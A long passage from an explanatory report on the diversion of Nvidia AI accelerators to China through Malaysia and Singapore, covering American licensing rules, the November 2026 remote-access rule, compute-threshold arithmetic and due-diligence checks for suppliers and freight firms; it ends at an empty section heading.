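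Other writers do not separate the two. A policy brief from Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, introduces its evidence of "chip diversions and computing power leakages" with a data centre in Malaysia that a Malaysian and a Chinese company developed together. Chips installed there are relevant to who controls computing power, but counting them as smuggled would make the estimate too high. The American rule on remote access of November 2026 may change which rentals are lawful, but the rented chips are still outside China.

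### Is large-scale diversion practical?

Nvidia has long argued that smuggling on this scale makes little sense because its largest systems are heavy and hard to hide, and because data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. In July 2025 it called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a republished Financial Times investigation. The company had also insisted that there was no evidence of any diversion, but the Texas guilty pleas have since provided some.

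The bulk of the equipment does little to hinder diversion. If all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate had travelled in packaged eight-chip servers of 208 kg, they would have weighed about 12,100 tonnes. Over two years, one large lorry a day could carry that load, at less than 17 tonnes a trip. Rack-sized systems are harder to move, but they are only part of the trade, and the Shanghai loan papers suggest that at least one reached China.

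The lack of support from Nvidia is a better argument against large-scale diversion, because accelerators break and a large training run needs thousands of them to work together. But local firms provide some of that support. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing banned Nvidia accelerators, and that one of them repaired up to 500 a month. These repairs show that owners can keep the chips running without Nvidia's help, but they can't be used to estimate how many were smuggled, because some were A100s that may predate the controls.

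Resellers' sales give a more direct estimate. Using contracts and information from people with knowledge of the deals, the Financial Times investigation estimated that distributors in three Chinese provinces had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors in three months. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that companies advertise restricted chips on their websites and in catalogues. It also found Chinese companies claiming to resell them to Russia, so a Chinese seller's stock may not stay in China.

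Lack of support probably limits what buyers do with smuggled chips more than how many they buy. A company that rents out eight-chip servers one at a time can tolerate a few failures. A developer that needs 20,000 accelerators to run together for months loses much more from failures, so it has a stronger reason to rent accelerators in Johor.

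## Deciding whether a sale needs a licence

Anyone who sells accelerators to a data centre in Johor, or sends them on from there, has to work out whether the shipment needs an American licence. There are five steps:

1. Classify the item.
2. Identify every party to the sale, and each party's ultimate parent.
3. Find the final destination.
4. Ask what the equipment is for, including who will use it remotely.
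5. Look for an exception, and for any reports that come with it.

The parties, the destination or the use alone can create a licence requirement, so a seller who knows that the buyer is Malaysian still has to ask about the buyer's parent company and customers. The rules have changed several times, and the version in force on the day of shipment applies.

| Date | What BIS did | Effect on a sale within Southeast Asia |
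|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Required licences for powerful accelerators going to China | None, if the goods stay in the region |
| 17 November 2023 | Added more countries, and companies anywhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Sales to a Chinese company's local subsidiary need a licence |
| 15 January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement | None before 15 May 2025 |
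| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce that rule | The 2023 position continues |
| 15 January 2026 | Relaxed its review of some applications for China | None |
| 31 May 2026 | Confirmed that the 2023 headquarters test still applied | No new requirement |
| 19 November 2026 | Added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and data centres with large Chinese customers | Most sales need a licence unless the recipient is American |

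The latest change is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency collects comments. The agency accepts comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change again.

### Classifying the chip and the server

The main entry for accelerators on the American control list is 3A090. It depends mostly on total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip falls under the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and high enough relative to the chip's area. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832.

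Computers containing such chips fall under 4A090, but a server with encryption functions may instead have a code such as 5A992.z. The November rule also covers those servers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Someone who searches a shipper's records only for 4A090 could therefore miss a controlled server.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It did so for Nvidia's data-centre chips in October 2023, some weeks before the new rule took effect, and for the H20 in April 2025. The H20's TPP of about 2,368 is under 4,800, and its performance is spread over too large an area for the 1,600 limit to apply. No one could have told from the chip's classification alone that Nvidia needed a licence to send it to China.

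### The parties and their parents

Selling a controlled accelerator to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor has required a licence since 17 November 2023. BIS gives the example of a cloud provider that is headquartered in China but located in another country.

A seller of goods made outside the United States has to check more than the buyer. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the law firm Wiley's alert on the 2023 rule, explains that the licensing test covers any party to the transaction, including a purchaser or an intermediate consignee. A server built in Taiwan for a wholly Malaysian buyer could therefore need a licence if the freight forwarder's parent company is in Shanghai.

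The test is where companies are headquartered, not the nationality of the people who run them. Shi Bingzhe's Chinese citizenship does not by itself make Superphi a Chinese company under this rule, but a parent company in China would.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide provision. When BIS stopped enforcing that provision, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) points out that the guidance describes a requirement that had existed since 2023, so a seller cannot treat 31 May 2026 as its starting date. However, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that the guidance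 did not oblige them to stop using, storing or servicing equipment they already had.

Sales to a company on the Entity List, such as Megaspeed since November 2026, need a licence wherever its parent is based. Whether sales to its unlisted subsidiaries need one is less certain. In September 2025, BIS published a rule that treats companies at least half owned by listed firms as listed too. It suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, sellers will have to trace a buyer's shareholdings as well as its headquarters. The rule was in force for about six weeks before the suspension, so a shipment to such a subsidiary in October 2025 may have needed a licence that the same shipment in December did not.

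### From Singapore to Malaysia before November 2026

An ordinary transfer of accelerators from Singapore to Malaysia needed no American licence in 2023 or 2024, and in 2025 BIS did not enforce the one requirement that would have covered it.

The licence requirement for accelerators first covered China, including Hong Kong, and later Macau as well. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended it to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the EAR's lists for national-security, missile and arms-embargo concerns. Malaysia is in none of these groups. Morrison Foerster describes Malaysia and the other four countries in the November 2026 rule as additions to those groups.

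Whether a sale in 2025 needed a licence is less clear. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the requirement stayed in the regulations until November 2026. If a Singapore reseller sold servers to an independent Malaysian company in September 2025, the sale therefore required a licence under the regulations, although BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

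Some transfers to Malaysia did need a licence, either throughout this period or from November 2023. These included sales to companies that were on the Entity List or had a Chinese parent, and sales in which the seller knew that the servers would go on to China.

To show diversion in the Singapore fraud cases, an investigator would therefore need evidence about the Malaysian recipient's parent or the servers' next journey.

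### Renting chips to customers in China

For most of this period, a Chinese company that could not buy a server could lawfully rent access to one remotely. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another Wiley alert. American controls therefore did not stop a data centre in Johor from serving customers in Beijing.

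Whether the purchase of the servers needed a licence was a separate question. Since 2023 the rules have required a licence for equipment that is "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Chinese company prepays for an entire cluster that a local firm then orders, BIS could argue that the hardware was for the Chinese company from the start. The local firm could reply that it owns the machines and sells only a service, which the 2009 opinion allows. This problem arises in Megaspeed's recorded dealings with Alibaba's subsidiary. The November rule does not settle it, because Morrison Foerster thinks some of what BIS now says about the legal status of earlier data centres is contestable.

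The position is clearer for later shipments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply accelerators to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. BIS will review applications case by case. The document uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where older rules use "AI", which matters when searching the text.

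The control also applies when a data centre takes on such a customer after its servers have arrived. The EAR counts a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, even if no hardware moves. The operator itself then needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original export. A server maker in Taiwan is also subject to the rule, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply.

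Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The exemption may be hard to police, since a customer could use the same accelerators to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night. The rule also appears not to cover data centres in the United States, because supplying chips to them is neither an export nor a transfer within a foreign country.

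### How many chips reach the threshold

A small data centre can exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 takes the total over the threshold.

The bit length matters more for a newer chip. Nvidia rates the eight-chip DGX B300 at about 108,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, or 13,500 trillion per chip. Multiplying 13,500 by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 54,000.

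| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, trillions | 1,979 (8-bit) | 13,500 (4-bit) |
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 54,000 |
| Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | 758 | 223 |
| Eight-chip servers needed | 95 | 28 |
| Power for those servers, before cooling | About 950 kW | About 406 kW |

At the $400,000 per server assumed earlier, 28 B300 servers cost about $11 million. The 17,928 GB300 chips in Speedmatrix's July 2025 order would come to more than 80 times the threshold.

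The EAR uses whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. For an H100, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic give the same result, but for a B300, 16-bit arithmetic gives a lower TPP of about 36,000. An operator that used the 16-bit figure for 30 servers would calculate a total of 8.6 million and think it was well below the threshold, when the correct total is almost 13 million. The EAR does not count the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse data, in which many of the numbers are zero.

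Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system, so the total can include more than one building. Two linked sites in Johor and Batam that each rent 15 B300 servers to the same Chinese company would together exceed the threshold, though neither would alone. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and that companies comment on how BIS should calculate the total. For now, an operator with several Chinese customers would be wise to count them all together.

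### Exceptions, reports and the review of applications

The most important exception in Southeast Asia is for American companies. A sale to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil does not need the new country licence if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Whoever makes the shipment must report it, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. The exception applies only to the country requirement, so an American cloud company's site in Johor still needs a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

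The other licence exceptions are of little use for current accelerators. BIS (2024) describes two for specified advanced-computing items. Notified Advanced Computing covers D:5 countries, Macau and companies headquartered there, and requires advance notice to BIS. Advanced Computing Authorized covers most D:1 and D:4 countries without notice. Both are mainly for consumer graphics cards and slower data-centre chips, and a B300 is far too powerful to qualify for either. A conditional clause in the November rule also gives some shipments that were already on their way 30 days to arrive.

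If no exception applies, the seller has to apply for a licence, and whether BIS is likely to grant it depends on the chip and the destination. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The change applies to the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, as long as they are already on sale in the United States and the exporter meets other conditions. A licence is still required, so a reseller who sent H200s to Shenzhen without one in February 2026 broke the rules, even though BIS might have granted it.

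The invented order from Taoyuan, for 100 servers, shows how the rules fit together.

| Shipment of the 100 servers | Is an American licence needed? |
|---|---|
| March 2026, to the Johor operator, which has no Chinese parent | BIS would not demand one |
| March 2026, to a Johor operator with a parent in Shenzhen | Yes, because of the parent |
| December 2026, to the original Johor operator | Yes, because of the destination |
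| December 2026, to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Johor | No, but the shipper must report it |
| December 2026, to the same subsidiary, which will rent 28 of the servers to an AI developer in Beijing | Yes, because of the use |
| December 2026, to a company in Osaka with no Chinese parent or customers | No |
| Either month, to a buyer in Shenzhen | Yes, because of the destination |

In every row, the reseller is in Singapore and may receive its invoice there.

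### Permits in Malaysia and Singapore

A seller with an American licence may still need a local permit. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The ministry relied on a part of the act that covers goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items and requires traders to notify the authorities at least 30 days before such goods leave.

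The Malaysian rule applies only to goods leaving the country, so it does not cover imports, a sale between two companies in Johor or the remote use of a server. A Malaysian company can therefore sell servers to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in the next building without a Malaysian permit, although the sale needs an American licence. The subsidiary would need a Malaysian permit only if it later wanted to ship the servers to China.

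Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering, which means arranging a sale between other countries. Its control list follows lists agreed by groups of governments. Those lists do not include the American entries for AI accelerators, so Singapore does not control a chip merely because it falls under 3A090. Some accelerator servers may still fall under older entries for fast computers or encryption, so an exporter has to check. The act also has a catch-all provision for goods connected with weapons of mass destruction, but it would not normally cover a server for training a commercial chatbot.

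A Singapore reseller may therefore comply with Singapore's strategic-goods law and still break the American rules. That law also does not regulate who rents a server. Lies to suppliers fall under the Penal Code.

### The effects of the November rule so far

The rule first visibly affected shipments that may well qualify for licences. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechSpot. Nvidia declined to comment. A manufacturer's halt can stop orders that BIS would approve, because it is a company's decision and not a legal ban. A sharp fall in server imports into Malaysia in the December 2026 trade statistics would therefore be weak evidence of how much of the earlier trade was diversion.

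Cloud companies complain that they do not know how to comply. One executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" while the 90 days were running out. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. Two people told the newspaper that some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million in credit for the project.

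The rule's unusual origin may add to the confusion, because companies with questions about the text will be asking BIS, which did not draft it. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that the rule came out as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. It portrays the Commerce Department as rushing to look tough after press reports that it had ignored smuggling. That may explain the rule's timing, and perhaps the lack of guidance, but the Malaysian seizures and American guilty pleas had already given the government reasons to act.

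Singapore responded cautiously. In a joint statement on 17 November, two ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring with American officials how to "facilitate trusted access" for Singapore companies (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). They also repeated that the government disapproves of companies using Singapore to evade foreign controls. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) presents the statement as a defence of the country's reputation. By then, Malaysia was already checking whether chips had left the country unlawfully.

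Both governments have a strong reason to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. The rule also lets the commerce secretary add countries to the five after consulting other senior officials.

### Arguments over licensing whole countries

BIS chose the five countries because it considers their risk of diversion "higher-than-normal". Its best argument for licensing every sale there, rather than only sales to Chinese-owned companies, is that the headquarters test depends on what the buyer tells the seller. A front company will conceal its real owner, and even a careful seller may not discover it. If the exporter has to apply for a licence, BIS can check the named parties against other applications and against intelligence that no seller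 has. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a senior executive helped to lift the company's own holds on suspicious orders, and he would have had less influence over a government licensing officer.

Country-wide licensing also makes violations easier to prove. Under the older rules, an investigator who found servers at an independent company in Johor had no case unless they were bound for China or another restricted buyer. Now the missing licence can be enough. The change will make diversion statistics harder to compare, because an unlicensed delivery to a Malaysian hospital counts as diversion from 19 November 2026 even if the servers stay there. A rise in reported diversion in 2027 could come entirely from the new definition.

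The main objection is that the measures would burden lawful buyers, who probably account for most of the trade. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that they could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. The burden will fall mostly on local and other non-American cloud companies, because their American competitors only have to report. According to Nvidia's earlier figures, almost all of its controlled equipment billed to Singapore was for American customers. If that is still true, this exclusion may cover most of that trade by value.

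The exclusion also weakens the rule, because an American headquarters is poor evidence that a buyer is honest. Hao Global was a Texas company, and defendants in several of the other smuggling cases worked through firms in California, Florida and Alabama. A shell company in Houston could claim to be equipping its own data centre in Johor, and BIS would have to detect the lie from the reports it receives.

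Smugglers who falsify papers will not apply for licences either, and they can move to countries outside the five. C4ADS traced some of the earlier shipments through India, which is not on the list. The new requirement will probably work best against large orders of new servers from established manufacturers, because those companies have too much to lose by shipping without a licence. It will have much less effect on sales of used machines between small dealers.

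Whether the benefit of requiring a licence outweighs the burden depends heavily on how fast BIS decides applications. An accelerator loses value while its buyer waits, and a university in Kuala Lumpur that wants 20 servers has to join the same queue as a cloud company that wants 2,000.

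## Checking the buyer and the cargo before dispatch

When a seller applies for a licence, BIS depends heavily on what the seller has found out about the buyer. The seller also has the most influence before dispatch, when it can still withhold the servers. After delivery, it can do little more than complain or sue. A freight firm can stop a shipment for as long as it holds the crates, though it usually knows much less about the sale than the seller does.

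A hypothetical order shows what a supplier can check. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, founded in 2024, asks a server maker for 500 servers with eight H200s each. At $240,000 per server, close to the price Speedmatrix agreed to pay for the same type, the order is worth $120 million. The company says it will install the servers in a data centre in Johor and rent them out.

### The official red flags

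A red flag is a circumstance that obliges a seller or carrier to inquire further before proceeding. The EAR have long contained a general list of red flags, such as a customer who declines routine installation or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds eleven for accelerators and the servers that contain them. It also recommends seven checks, mainly for new customers and cloud providers outside Country Group A:1 of the EAR. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia is in that group.

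The guidance is advisory, and a company may keep its own procedures if they work better. But a seller that goes ahead with a sale despite an obvious red flag gives prosecutors evidence that it knew what was happening.

No later document appears to have replaced the guidance, although the November 2026 rule has made parts of it out of date. For example, BIS recommended extra scrutiny of data centres that can run at least 10 megawatts of accelerator servers. Under the new rule, renting 28 B300 servers to one Chinese company is enough to require a licence, and together those servers draw only about 0.4 megawatts. A site just below 10 megawatts could exceed the new limit more than twentyfold.

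### Owners, history and money

The supplier first needs to know who owns the Kuala Lumpur company, up to the ultimate parent. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises resellers as well as exporters to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. BIS treats it as a red flag if the supplier cannot work out where the parent is headquartered, or if the customer refuses to say.

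A company register may not show who controls the buyer, because the listed shareholder can be a nominee, who holds the shares for somebody else. Nominees are lawful, and investors use them for privacy or convenience. Singapore requires companies to record who ultimately controls them, but the public cannot search those records. A supplier can ask the buyer for a copy and compare it with who seems to make the decisions during negotiations. If the sole shareholder never attends a meeting and every decision comes from an office in Shenzhen, the supplier should ask what role that office plays. The office may belong to a consultant. A Chinese engineer on the buyer's staff is not in itself a reason for suspicion.

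BIS recommends checking whether the customer was founded after October 2022, when the controls began. A customer raises a red flag if it received no advanced chips before then, or if it did but its purchases have risen significantly since. Together, these two flags cover almost every growing AI company, because demand for accelerators took off soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The flags are useful for deciding whom to question, but they are weak evidence of diversion.

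More specific warning signs are more useful. BIS mentions companies with little online presence, websites whose English version differs suspiciously from those in other languages, and a line of business that does not fit the order. The Kuala Lumpur company might have a plain website because it has three large clients and no need to advertise, but then it can probably supply a reference from one of them.

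None of the eleven flags concerns the source of payment, which is surprising given how much prosecutors rely on bank records. Before signing a contract with a two-year-old company, the supplier should ask where the $120 million is coming from. If a leasing company or a bank is paying, the finance agreement may help locate the hardware, because lenders usually want to know where their collateral will be. If the money is a deposit from a future tenant in China, the supplier has to consider whether the hardware is "for" that tenant, which could require a separate licence.

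### Does the site have enough power?

The buyer's claim about the data centre is easier to test than its ownership, because servers need a lot of electricity. An H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so an order of 500 needs about 5 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads raise this to about 7 megawatts, assuming the data centre uses 1.4 times as much electricity as its computers alone, a ratio called power usage effectiveness.

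Suppose the buyer then produces a lease for 1 megawatt. If, as is usual for data centres, the lease counts only the power for the tenant's own equipment, that is enough to run 100 of the servers. If it also has to cover cooling, it is enough for 71. Servers do not always draw full power, but even at half power only 200 would fit, so the buyer has to explain the rest of the order.

| The buyer's explanation | What could confirm it | What the supplier might do |
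|---|---|---|
| A second hall opens in March | The data centre's written confirmation, with the date of its grid connection | Send 100 servers now and the others when the hall is ready |
| The other 400 are for a site in Batam | A separate lease there | Repeat the calculation for Batam and check the licence |
| Delivery times are long, so it is ordering early | A named warehouse and an insurance policy | Offer to store the servers until the site is ready |
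| It will sell them to other companies | Those companies' names, addresses and parents | Check each company as if it had ordered directly |
| It will not say | Nothing | Refuse |

The first four explanations are all common in honest business. The offer to deliver in stages is a good test, because a buyer whose building is late loses very little by accepting it. If a buyer has nowhere to put all 500 but insists on receiving them at once, that is harder to explain.

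BIS recommends asking the data centre, as well as the buyer, for a written statement. The data centre's statement should confirm that the end user may operate there and that the site can run that type of server. BIS also recommends site visits, or independent certified auditors where the supplier cannot go.

A buyer that passes the capacity check may still be dishonest. A 7-megawatt lease could be genuine, but the space might already be full of other machines. The buyer could also show the same lease to five suppliers and order 500 servers from each, and every supplier would find the power sufficient. A supplier should therefore ask the data centre how much of the leased capacity is still free and whether any other supplier has asked about it. It should also look up the data centre's telephone number itself rather than take it from the lease, since prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege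 that the defendants used false leases.

### Resale and the distributor's customers

BIS suggests that each customer state whether it will use the equipment, keep it in stock, resell it to a named company or rent out its computing power. The customer should also certify that it will follow the EAR and pass the same requirements on to anyone it sells the equipment to.

A supplier will probably get better information from a contract that allows resale after notice, with the new buyer's name and the servers' serial numbers, than from one that bans resale. A ban gives the supplier a simple claim for breach of contract, but it also gives an honest reseller a reason to lie. If the contract allows resale, the supplier may want the right to refuse the new buyer and to inspect the servers later.

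Distributors are harder to check because they fear that a supplier will take their customers if it learns who those customers are. As a compromise, the distributor can disclose its customers to an outside law firm, which screens them and tells the server maker only whether it found a problem. Alternatively, the server maker's compliance staff can keep the names from its sales staff, although the distributor has to trust them to do so.

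Each additional reseller makes it harder for the server maker to verify the final user. The server maker can require its distributor to check the next buyer, but it has no contract with the companies beyond that. If there are three resellers between the factory and the data centre, the server maker may be relying on a check by a company it has never heard of. To reduce this risk, the server maker can insist on the name of the final user before dispatch, or sell controlled equipment only through distributors that sell directly to users.

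The US government sometimes knows more about these later buyers than the supplier does. In 2023, BIS began looking for companies in third countries that were still sending sensitive goods to Russia. More than twenty American companies received letters naming over 600 such companies, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. The same method would suit accelerators, although those letters did not concern chips for China. A supplier that sells to a company named in such a letter will find it hard to claim ignorance.

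If the buyer is a cloud company, the supplier also has to ask about its tenants. BIS treats it as a red flag if a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Renting 758 of the 4,000 H200s in the invented order to one Chinese company would exceed the threshold in the November rule. If the buyer does not yet know who its tenants will be, the supplier can make it promise to report any large Chinese tenant before the service starts, but somebody will have to check later that it kept the promise.

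### Sell, ask more or refuse

After these checks, the supplier can sell, ask for more information or refuse. It can sell if the answers are consistent and at least the important ones come from somebody other than the buyer. It should ask for more if a red flag has an innocent explanation that a document or a visit could confirm. It should refuse, even without proof of a crime, if the buyer will not answer or changes its story each time a document contradicts it. Under the EAR's general guidance, a supplier that still has concerns after asking should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application.

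The supplier should date its notes. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre control in the November rule depends on what the seller knew at the time of the transaction. A file put together after a subpoena arrives will be less convincing evidence of that.

The person who decides whether to accept an order should not earn commission on it. At an assumed rate of 0.5%, the $120 million order is worth $600,000 to the salesperson, who loses all of it if the company refuses the order. Supermicro's experience shows that the risk extends beyond senior management. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the directors' investigation found no evidence against current senior management. But the company disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and dismissed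 some of them, according to Tiger Brokers' *Super Micro Completes Probe, Clears Senior Management in Alleged Smuggling Scheme*. Supermicro had earlier appointed an acting compliance chief who reports to its general counsel.

Separate reporting lines help only if staff outside the compliance department pass on what they notice. Ford, a trade consultant, recommends also training engineers, purchasing staff, logistics staff and customer service, because they all influence export decisions. An engineer may be the first to hear that the buyer does not want anyone to install the servers. Companies could also hold back part of a salesperson's commission until the data centre confirms installation, to give the salesperson a reason to care what happens after dispatch.

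Even a careful supplier can mistake well-made false documents for real evidence. All the documents a buyer provides count as one source, so checking with a second source is more useful than asking the buyer for another document. The second source could be the buyer's landlord, its electricity company, or an auditor whom the supplier has chosen and paid.

### Why deliberate ignorance is no defence

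A seller has little to gain by not asking questions when it expects a bad answer, because a court can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. The 2025 guidance also forbids companies to "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement.

BIS's general guidance warns that a policy of avoiding bad information does not protect a company and will usually count against it. Suppose the server maker's sales manager hears that 400 of the servers are for a client in Shanghai and tells his staff to stop discussing the client in e-mails. The company's file then shows no sign of a problem, but his instruction is evidence that he knew what the file would otherwise have shown. By contrast, a supplier that asks for the lease, telephones the landlord and hears a convincing lie from an accomplice has made a mistake but has not avoided information.

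Ignorance is not a defence, because suppliers could then protect themselves by not checking their sales. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, honest mistakes in classifying goods do not lead to criminal prosecution, but going ahead despite a high probability of evasion does. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* notes that foreign companies also risk being added to the Entity List for helping to train certain AI models for Chinese parties, even if they break no rule.

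Under the general guidance, a seller may rely on what its customer tells it unless there are red flags. But the flags for accelerators are so broad that nearly every new customer raises at least one, so the seller has to inquire almost every time. For the weaker flags, a short note explaining why the circumstance is harmless may be enough.

### What freight firms can see

A forwarder or an airline handles thousands of consignments a week and does not negotiate the sales. It has only some of the information a supplier can request, but it may notice things the supplier never will.

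| Firm | What it can notice | What it usually cannot know | A good reason to stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder | The route, the consignee and late instructions | Who will use the goods | The final recipient is another forwarder |
| Carrier | The number, size and weight of the crates | Whether the description is true | The weight does not fit the description |
| Warehouse | Damaged seals, new labels and who collects the crates | Who owns the goods after each sale | A customer wants new labels and gives no reason |
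| Customs broker | The declared value, product code and permits | What is inside the crates | The invoice and the declaration describe different goods |

Most of this cargo is sealed. Opening a crate can damage the goods, break a customs seal or breach the contract with the owner, and a warehouse worker who opened one might not recognise an H200. Airports use X-ray machines mainly to find explosives. Freight firms therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as a very large insurance value for "computer components". Many lawful shippers also use vague descriptions like this, so the firm should begin by asking for the model number.

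BIS also lists as a red flag an ultimate consignee that would not normally need many accelerators, such as a freight forwarder, a mail centre or a bank. A forwarder can legitimately be the intermediate consignee, but if it is listed as the ultimate consignee, someone has either filled in the form wrongly or is hiding the real recipient. One telephone call may be enough to find out which.

### Duties under American and local law

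The EAR apply to freight firms as well as sellers, so a firm can be liable without owning the goods or choosing the buyer. Nobody may transport, store, forward or finance goods subject to the rules while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. For exports from the United States, the rules also restrict delivery in countries that the export papers do not name, and US authorities can order a carrier to return or unload a shipment.

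BIS can seek civil penalties even from a carrier that did not know a shipment was illegal. FedEx challenged this in court, arguing that it could not check the contents of millions of packages, but a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it in 2022. In practice, carriers have to screen names and addresses against the government's lists, but nobody expects them to open every box.

A forwarder in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore also has duties under local law. Filing a false customs declaration is an offence in both countries, and blaming the client may not be a sufficient defence for the broker who files it. In Malaysia, the forwarder must check whether the goods need an export or transit permit. In Singapore, a company must report goods to the police if, in the course of its business, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that they are the proceeds of a crime. Fraud on a server maker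 would be such a crime, but a breach of the American export rules alone probably would not. Telling the customer about the report can be an offence, so staff who answer the customer's calls need to know what they may say.

US law generally lets a private company decide whether to report a suspicion to BIS, but a company that knows of a violation must not help complete it. It may need BIS's permission to send the crates back to the factory, so it should ask a lawyer before moving them.

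Laws can also conflict. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue firms that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. A forwarder with offices in Houston and Shanghai may therefore be penalized in the United States for delivering the servers or sued in China for refusing. Privacy laws may also limit what a buyer can disclose about the individuals behind it. Neither problem excuses a delivery that violates the EAR, but both are reasons for a forwarder to agree contract terms before the cargo arrives. Those terms can let it hold goods while it makes inquiries and charge the customer for storage.

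### A late change of consignee

A change of consignee in transit deserves more attention than almost anything else a forwarder sees. Suppose 100 of the invented servers are in a warehouse at Kuala Lumpur airport, and the cloud company e-mails the forwarder to send them to a trading firm in Bangkok instead of Johor. The data centre may be late, or the company may need cash and have found a buyer. Both happen every day in ordinary trade.

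If an e-mail asks for a change of consignee, the forwarder should hold the crates and confirm by telephone that the e-mail is genuine. It should then get the new consignee's full name and address, the name of the end user and the reason for the change. Because the company that requested the change would only repeat its explanation, the forwarder should also ask the server maker or the licence holder whether the original licence covers the new delivery. A licence for one recipient does not automatically cover another.

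If the answers are satisfactory, the parties can correct the papers and ship the crates, perhaps a few days late. If the server maker has never heard of the Bangkok firm, or the new address is another warehouse with no named user, the forwarder should hold the crates and get legal advice.

The server maker may object that the forwarder revealed a confidential customer, or the cloud company may object that the forwarder told the cloud company's supplier about a sale. A clause in the original contract can address both complaints by allowing the forwarder to tell the exporter about any change of consignee.

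### What recent penalties punished

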